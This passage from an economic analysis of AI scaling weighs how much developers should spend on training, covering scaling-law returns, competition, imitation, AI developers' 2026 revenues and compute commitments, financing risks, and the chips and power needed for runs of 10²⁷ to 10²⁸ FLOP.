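A tiny exponent can also justify a large budget. If the work done with AI were worth $1 trillion a year and a developer could collect all of it, an exponent of 0.028 would justify spending $28 billion a year on compute. But an exponent that small can't justify spending that grows much faster than the use of AI does.

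### Altman's claim about value

In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that the socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". In the model above, super-exponential means that g rises with capability. Then gb must eventually pass 1, whatever its value today, so Altman's conclusion would hold in the long run.

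A developer could go bankrupt well before gb reaches the turning point of 1. If gb is 0.2 now and rises by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 1 only after a 10,000-fold increase. Altman's post includes no measurement of how value grows, so readers can't tell from it whether the turning point is past, near or out of reach.

He does give one reason to expect value to grow. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, he says, and lower prices lead to much more use. More use raises V and therefore the best budget. But revenue from a given level of AI shrinks unless its use grows as fast as its price falls.

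AI's value to society also differs from its developers' revenue. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people seldom think about the companies that make it. If a developer collects only a tenth of the value it creates, its best budget falls tenfold when value is linear in capability and a hundredfold when gb is 0.5. So even if Altman is right about AI's value to the world, he could be wrong about how much private investors should spend.

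### Ord's paradox

In an essay for Forethought, Ord asks why people were so impressed by scaling laws in which accuracy, the reciprocal of loss, rises only as the twentieth root of compute. He thinks better methods don't resolve this paradox, because they reduce the compute needed for each gain in accuracy without changing how steeply that requirement rises.

Suppose value rises as some power m of accuracy, measured here as the reciprocal of loss. Value then rises as compute to the power m/20, so returns to compute increase only if m is above 20. An exponent that high is possible because the reciprocal of loss doesn't measure what people will pay for, and a small change in it can separate a model that finishes a job from one that doesn't.

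Ord himself says that financial returns could climb steeply with technical quality. If they rose faster than spending, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He adds that early enthusiasts saw a lot of room to grow, because a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system able to replace more than half of human labour would be worth the cost.

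Reaching such a system requires money, and Ord suggests that each model might earn enough to pay for the next. We can check when that works using Amodei's stylised figures from the interview with Patel. A model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion, of which $1 billion goes on running it. That leaves $3 billion, while the company is already spending $10 billion on training the next model. If gb is 0.5, the tenfold increase in compute raises the $3 billion to $9.5 billion, so the new model loses half a billion dollars. It is more profitable than another $1 billion model only if gb is above 0.6.

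Investment could fall before AI becomes transformative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects the next generation of training runs to cost $1 billion to $10 billion and warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue doesn't follow. Progress would then depend more on better methods.

### Whether a lead lasts

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, ask what a growing budget buys that a fixed one does not. One developer in their model spends $1,000 on training every year. Another starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. With the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, the gap in loss after t years is

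gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

where 0.85 is the reducible loss that $1,000 buys at the start. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes. It peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is 0.09, although the large developer now spends about $340 million. After 15 years it is 0.03, and the large developer spends about $200 billion. With the much smaller exponent from Kaplan's 2020 experiments, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

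If customers can get nearly the same model from a cheaper supplier, the expensive supplier can't charge much more. This argument assumes that better methods reach everyone and that a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues are themselves unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, or for contests, where a slight edge can decide who wins.

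A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues showed how much depends on the second premise. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap closes on any score with an upper limit. The gap never closes if the score follows Altman's logarithm. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the large developer's lead grows by 5.5 points each year that its spending grows 3.6-fold.

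The small developer catches up on a score with no upper limit if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some conditions on how smoothly the score grows. If the score grows at exactly that rate, the gap stays constant. The logarithms of 3.9^t and 14^t are 1.37t and 2.64t, which keep a constant ratio, so taking the logarithm again leaves a gap of 0.66.

A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a bigger computer. But someone who has to beat another chess engine still benefits from one. Fogelson and colleagues similarly contrast a programmer who wants a few hours of an agent's work to be right with one who wants to hand over ever longer jobs, and only the second will keep paying for a larger model.

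This is a good answer to the claim that big spenders must lose their advantage, but it doesn't show that they will keep it. They have to lead in something customers pay for, and customers whose work is already done well enough may not care whether a model can do longer jobs. Keeping methods secret would also slow the small developer down, but scores with a ceiling would still converge eventually as long as some improvements keep spreading.

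### Diminishing returns as a departure from the forecast

Gwern Branwen defines diminishing returns in terms of which results should change people's minds. In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner argued on the blog Econlib that someone who has absorbed ten good economics books would learn far less than ten times as much from a hundred more. He thought language models faced the same problem, and cited a report that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had fallen short of expectations.

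Branwen replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured how fast and used the resulting power laws to design their models. The rumours mattered only because they suggested results worse than the power laws predicted, which is how *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines diminishing returns. Branwen had earlier used the phrase more loosely in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which described GPT-3 as an increase in size that "did not run into diminishing or negative returns".

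His comment also listed what might have gone wrong with the new models, and each possibility affects a budget differently. If a company used too little extra compute, a disappointing model is not evidence about b or v. If text prediction improved as forecast but test scores did not, b is lower than the company thought. If scores improved but users did not care, v is lower than it thought.

Branwen's definition helps a researcher judge when a result is surprising, but an investor also needs to know what the predicted gain will sell for. In the linear example, raising the budget from $4 billion to $40 billion adds exactly the predicted 10 points. Those points are worth $10 billion and cost $36 billion, so the investment loses $26 billion even though the scaling law held.

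### Thresholds, rivals and feedback

The spending model so far is for a single developer with smooth gains and known demand. Relaxing any one of these assumptions changes the best budget, sometimes by a lot.

Many tasks are worth little to automate until a model is reliable enough, and then worth a great deal. In the linear column of the table, the best budget is $4.34 billion and the profit is $6 billion. If a task becomes automatable at $16 billion and is worth more than $6 billion, the best budget jumps to $16 billion. Otherwise, it stays at $4.34 billion. A threshold can therefore raise the best budget, but once a model has passed it, the next dollar is worth no more than before.

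With many customers, the steps merge into a curve. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, assume that each customer buys only if a model's quality exceeds a personal minimum. If the number of customers at each minimum is inversely proportional to that minimum, the highest price a token can sell for rises with the logarithm of quality. If the minimums are evenly spread, that price rises in proportion to quality. A firm without rivals then chooses its model size, how much text to train on and how much to sell to maximise profit.

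Hao and Merrill derive an upper limit of 4.1-fold annual growth in training spending if capability grows with the logarithm of compute. Actual spending grew about 3.6-fold a year, which is under the limit, since training compute grew fivefold a year and compute per dollar grew 1.37-fold by their figures. They conclude that the industry is spending too fast because they compare the limit, which is in dollars, with the fivefold growth in FLOP.

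Their conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. A firm that maximises profit won't spend more on training than it earns. In their logarithmic case, revenue grows at most with the square of the logarithm of quality, because a better model sells more tokens at a higher price. Spending therefore can't keep growing exponentially unless the market itself grows. If price rises in proportion to quality, spending can grow about 5.5-fold a year under the same equations. The equations also imply that a firm short of training text should spend less as compute gets cheaper, because it has no use for the extra compute.

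The best training budget grows with the number of users, because a developer pays for training once and can sell the result to everyone. Doubling the users doubles the budget in the linear case and quadruples it when gb is 0.5. Running costs lower the best budget, because only what is left of each sale after paying for inference counts towards v. A larger model that costs more to run therefore has to sell at a higher price.

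Rewards for being ahead push spending up, even when nobody gets ahead. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $20 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. When both spend x, an extra dollar raises the chance of winning by 1/(4x), so the last dollar pays for itself at

20/(4x) = 1

or x = $5 billion. Each company spends $5 billion for the same even chance it would have had if both had spent half as much. Amodei asked in the interview whether a company would gain much from buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion.

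Imitation lowers the return on any one model. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. If imitation shortens the time a model earns money from a year to six months, v halves, and so does the best budget in the linear case. But Patel suggested that a company that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Imitation therefore makes each model less profitable while forcing companies to replace it sooner.

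Uncertain demand justifies more caution than the simple model implies. Companies have to commit to data centres a year or two before they use them. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy, and Fortune (2026) reported this as his reason for spending less than rivals. Because overestimating demand could bankrupt a developer rather than just reduce its profit, the best budget is lower than average demand would suggest.

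AI that speeds up its own development would justify more spending. Suppose every 1% increase in effective compute yields a model whose help with research raises effective compute by a further r%. The gains compound, so 1% more compute eventually becomes 1/(1 − r)% more effective compute. With r at 0.5, b doubles and the best budget in the linear case rises from $4.34 billion to $8.68 billion. As r approaches 1, the best budget grows without limit. Ord thinks the hope of reaching self-improvement is one reason companies accept such inefficient scaling. The gain is smaller if the improvements arrive late or leak to competitors, and a company that spends on this basis has to guess r because nobody has measured it.

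## What costs, revenues and prices show about the returns so far

Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that its models bring in enough revenue within months to cover the cost of the compute used to develop them, but OpenAI's accounts suggest that its models don't yet bring in enough to cover the cost of running the business. Neither company's accounts show how much revenue a larger training run would add, because sales also depend on better methods and on how widely people have adopted AI.

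### What a training run costs

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a run from its compute:

cost = C/(peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch assumes a chip that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaches 15–35% of that speed in pretraining, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At the middle of both ranges, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million. The cost is $120 million at the highest speed and lowest rent, and $560 million at the lowest speed and highest rent.

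That fits Poleg's chart of Epoch's data up to July 2026, in *The price of the frontier*, where the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Over a little more than three years, that is about twofold a year, which is lower than earlier estimates. A 2024 Epoch AI study found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found 2.8-fold for the largest models. Growth may have slowed, or the recent estimates may be too low, since the leading companies now disclose so little. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, by Epoch AI's count, mostly because developers spent more.

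Final training runs account for a small share of spending on research and development (R&D) compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that 9.6% of it went on final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax, though MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its Hailuo models are excluded. At a share of 10%, a company that spends $250 million on a final run spends another $2.25 billion on other R&D compute.

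Developers also need compute to serve users. In 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. R&D therefore took a larger share than in 2025, even though sales had multiplied. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

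### Whether a model pays for itself

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That revenue is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss at $10.9 billion. A later article by Landymore puts it at $13.5 billion, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out some costs.

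OpenAI's annualised revenue, which extrapolates from its latest sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not changed in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Such figures can vary with the method used to calculate them. In October, OpenAI gave investors a figure about $20 billion lower than one already in circulation. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the gap to method rather than lost sales.

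To find out whether models earn back their cost, we can separate what Anthropic earned from existing models from what it spent on their successors. In the first half of 2026 it had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. This leaves out pay in shares and an accounting charge on convertible notes that produced an $80 billion paper loss. Suppose that two thirds of the compute bill, or $6.0 billion, went on future models. Adding that back gives

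1.6 + 6.0 = $7.6 billion

earned by existing models after serving costs, salaries and other expenses, or about $1.3 billion a month. If those models came out of the $4.1 billion of R&D compute from 2025, they paid it back in a little over three months. Some of them also used compute from early 2026. Adding two thirds of the first quarter's bill raises the cost to $6.3 billion and the payback time to five months.

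A year of R&D is a better unit for this calculation than a single release. Anthropic released new models every month or two in the second half of 2026, and each reused much of the research behind the previous one.

Anthropic has more to earn back on its next set of models. If its fourth-quarter compute bill equals its third, its R&D compute for 2026 will come to about $19 billion. On the same assumptions, existing models earned about $8.5 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate paying back $19 billion would take almost seven months. The payback time has doubled even though monthly earnings have more than doubled since the first half of the year.

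In 2025, Anthropic's revenue after inference costs was $1.8 billion, less than half of what it spent on R&D compute. Tully reports that its revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. You's figure for compute implies about $1.70 for the third quarter.

The same calculation for OpenAI gives a loss. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $12.5 billion a quarter if it spends evenly. If two thirds of that went to R&D, adding that $8.3 billion back to the third-quarter result still leaves a loss of $2.6 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI's existing models lost money even before counting the compute used to train them. One reason may be that OpenAI serves a huge number of people who pay nothing, and it only began showing them advertisements in February 2026. Two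 companies with comparable models can evidently get very different returns, depending on who their customers are.

### Progress or wider use

In the third quarter, Anthropic's annualized revenue was 15 times its 2025 revenue, and its annualized compute spending was six times the 2025 level. If compute alone had driven this growth, revenue would be growing as compute to the power 1.5, well above the threshold of 1 for increasing returns. But other changes during the year, including better methods, also contributed. Causation also runs partly the other way, because a company with more customers has to buy more compute to serve them.

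You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, ask whether revenue comes from better models or from more people using existing ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have passed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth could slow once most programmers have such an agent, unless later models pass further thresholds.

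OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months in the autumn, which shows that sales can stall even when a company releases a more capable model. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest pretraining loss of any model OpenAI has released and ranks near the top on benchmarks. Yet *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people familiar with the company blame the model's disappointing debut for the stalled sales. Two months is a short period, and customers may have been choosing Anthropic over OpenAI rather than turning away from better models.

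### What buyers pay for better models

The Information reported in October 2026 that a model with a 10-point capability lead draws 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. If a tenfold increase in compute produced that lead, traffic would grow as compute to the power 0.08, compared with 0.23 a year earlier. Traffic would grow far more slowly than compute in both cases, but a large run could still be worth its price. If spending followed traffic, a 20% gain would bring a company with $50 billion of annual revenue another $10 billion a year before serving costs, four times the price of a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

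Traffic is an imperfect measure of willingness to pay, because developers may use an expensive model sparingly and send routine work to a cheap one. A company also gets no extra traffic from an improvement that its competitors match, even if every customer benefits. The effect could have been smaller in 2026 because cheaper models had become good enough, or because developers had built their tools around one supplier and found it hard to switch.

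The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to the Epoch estimate given earlier. Falling prices show that supply has become cheaper and that suppliers compete, but not that buyers value the work less. A firm that once paid $10 for a task and now pays $1 may still think it worth $10, even though the developer's revenue from that task has dropped by 90%. To learn what buyers will pay for improvement, we would need to know how much more they spend on a new model when last year's costs much less.

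Total spending has risen despite the lower prices because use has grown faster than costs have fallen, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Agents account for part of this. The research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, but finds that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots, R&D World reports. After a 90% fall, a task done by an agent would cost between half and three times what it costs with a chatbot now.

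Some of the 2026 revenue may not last. R&D World describes a fashion for judging staff by how much AI they used, which seems to have raised Anthropic's sales before companies turned against the practice. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, the value they expected often "didn't arrive". Altman called concern over cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. However, Tully reports that 11,900 businesses were each paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. This spending doesn't show that buyers are satisfied, since a disappointed company may keep paying for a while in the hope of later gains.

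### The building boom and its risks

Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported the same month that, by Bloomberg's count, these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

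AI developers have also made large spending commitments. Tully counts $630 billion of Anthropic contracts, of which $441 billion (70%) cannot be cancelled. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total, and Mowshowitz gives a higher one, about $800 billion. OpenAI has $750 billion of commitments through 2030 and expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

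In November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices depended on AI producing the profits investors expect. Circular financing means that a supplier helps fund purchases of its own products, so if the customer gets into trouble, the supplier loses both a sale and a loan.

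Stanford's AI100 study, which a panel of experts writes every five years, was blunter. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, recounts its conclusion that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits do not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. The panel also thought scaling was running short of good data and had become too expensive. Anthropic's profit doesn't refute the economic verdict, which concerns the whole economy. The panel's view of scaling looks weaker now, since OpenAI and Anthropic soon afterwards published pretraining losses that were still falling.

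This spending is a cost that reflects what companies expect to earn from all uses of their data centres, so it doesn't measure the returns to training. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at $250 million equals about 0.03% of the four companies' capital spending for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Much of the money pays for buildings, power contracts and chips that will serve customers for years. If capital spending doubled because more people used existing models, a chart of capability against investment would show falling returns even though training was as productive as before. The value of data centres could also crash because companies built too many, even if models kept improving on schedule.

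### A forecast for billion- and trillion-dollar models

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Scaling AI*, a report that used scaling laws to predict what share of programs written by much more expensive AI models would pass their tests.

| Computing budget | Predicted pass rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
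| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

By this forecast, halving the failure rate of a billion-dollar model would cost a thousand times as much. But when CSET published the forecast, the record pass rates were already higher than every pass rate it predicted, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Three years later, according to Poleg's figures, no one had yet trained a billion-dollar model.

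CSET's forecast assumed that methods would not improve. If efficiency triples each year, a $100 million run matches a billion-dollar run using the original methods after about two years, and a trillion-dollar one after a little over eight. Even that rate of improvement would have been too slow to explain the records, which had already been set when CSET made its forecast. CSET's curve may have been a fair estimate of the effect of compute alone, but it poorly predicted which programs AI would soon be able to write.

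CSET also saw early signs that diminishing returns were reducing the drive for larger models. The cost of the most expensive training run has since grown about tenfold, so the drive continued. CSET's suggestion that a small improvement in performance might unlock a valuable capability has held up better, and You and Bye explain the revenue from coding agents in a similar way.

### The next tenfold and hundredfold increases

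Epoch's cost formula also shows what larger runs would require. The table uses the middle of its ranges and today's prices.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Chips for a 100-day run | Chips for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $0.25 billion | 47,000 | 17,000 |
| 10²⁷ | $2.5 billion | 470,000 | 170,000 |
| 10²⁸ | $25 billion | 4.7 million | 1.7 million |

The largest companies could increase training compute tenfold from 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a little over a quarter of them for 100 days. But OpenAI also uses those chips to run experiments and serve customers, and it would have to give up some of that work.

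A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need all of those chips for nine months. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 6 gigawatts, if each chip and its share of a server draws 1.3 kilowatts. That is over four times the capacity of the five data centres that developers are building for Anthropic. Newer chips do more work per watt, and companies can split a run among several sites, but large grid connections are scarce and take years to arrange.

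Developers can add only a little more compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year and supplied about a third of past growth in compute, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If training times then stopped growing, compute would grow 3.1-fold a year instead of 4.4-fold, and a tenfold increase would take about two years instead of about 19 months.

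After that, growth depends on chips. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if the largest training run uses a constant share of new chips, its compute will grow tenfold in two and a half years and a hundredfold in five. A developer could go faster by giving one run a larger share. A hundredfold increase would also need about ten times as much training text, which may be more than is publicly available.

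Whether investors will pay is harder to predict. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the first limit. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, and Google, which designs them, guaranteed most of the money. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part of the chip loan and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, which is also repaid last. At 8.5%, interest on the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75% would be $660 million a year higher.

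Those guarantees make large loans possible, but they are also a form of the circular financing that worries the Bank of England. Epoch's analysis dates from August, before OpenAI's revenue stalled. By December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, while Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Lenders and shareholders seem much more willing to finance a company's expansion while its revenue is growing than after growth stops.

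A run ten times larger could fit within that kind of funding. A run a hundred times larger would cost $25 billion on its own. If final runs remained about a tenth of R&D compute, the whole programme would cost $250 billion, roughly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in each year. Cheaper chips would reduce that sum. Spending less on experiments would too, but it could slow the search for better methods.
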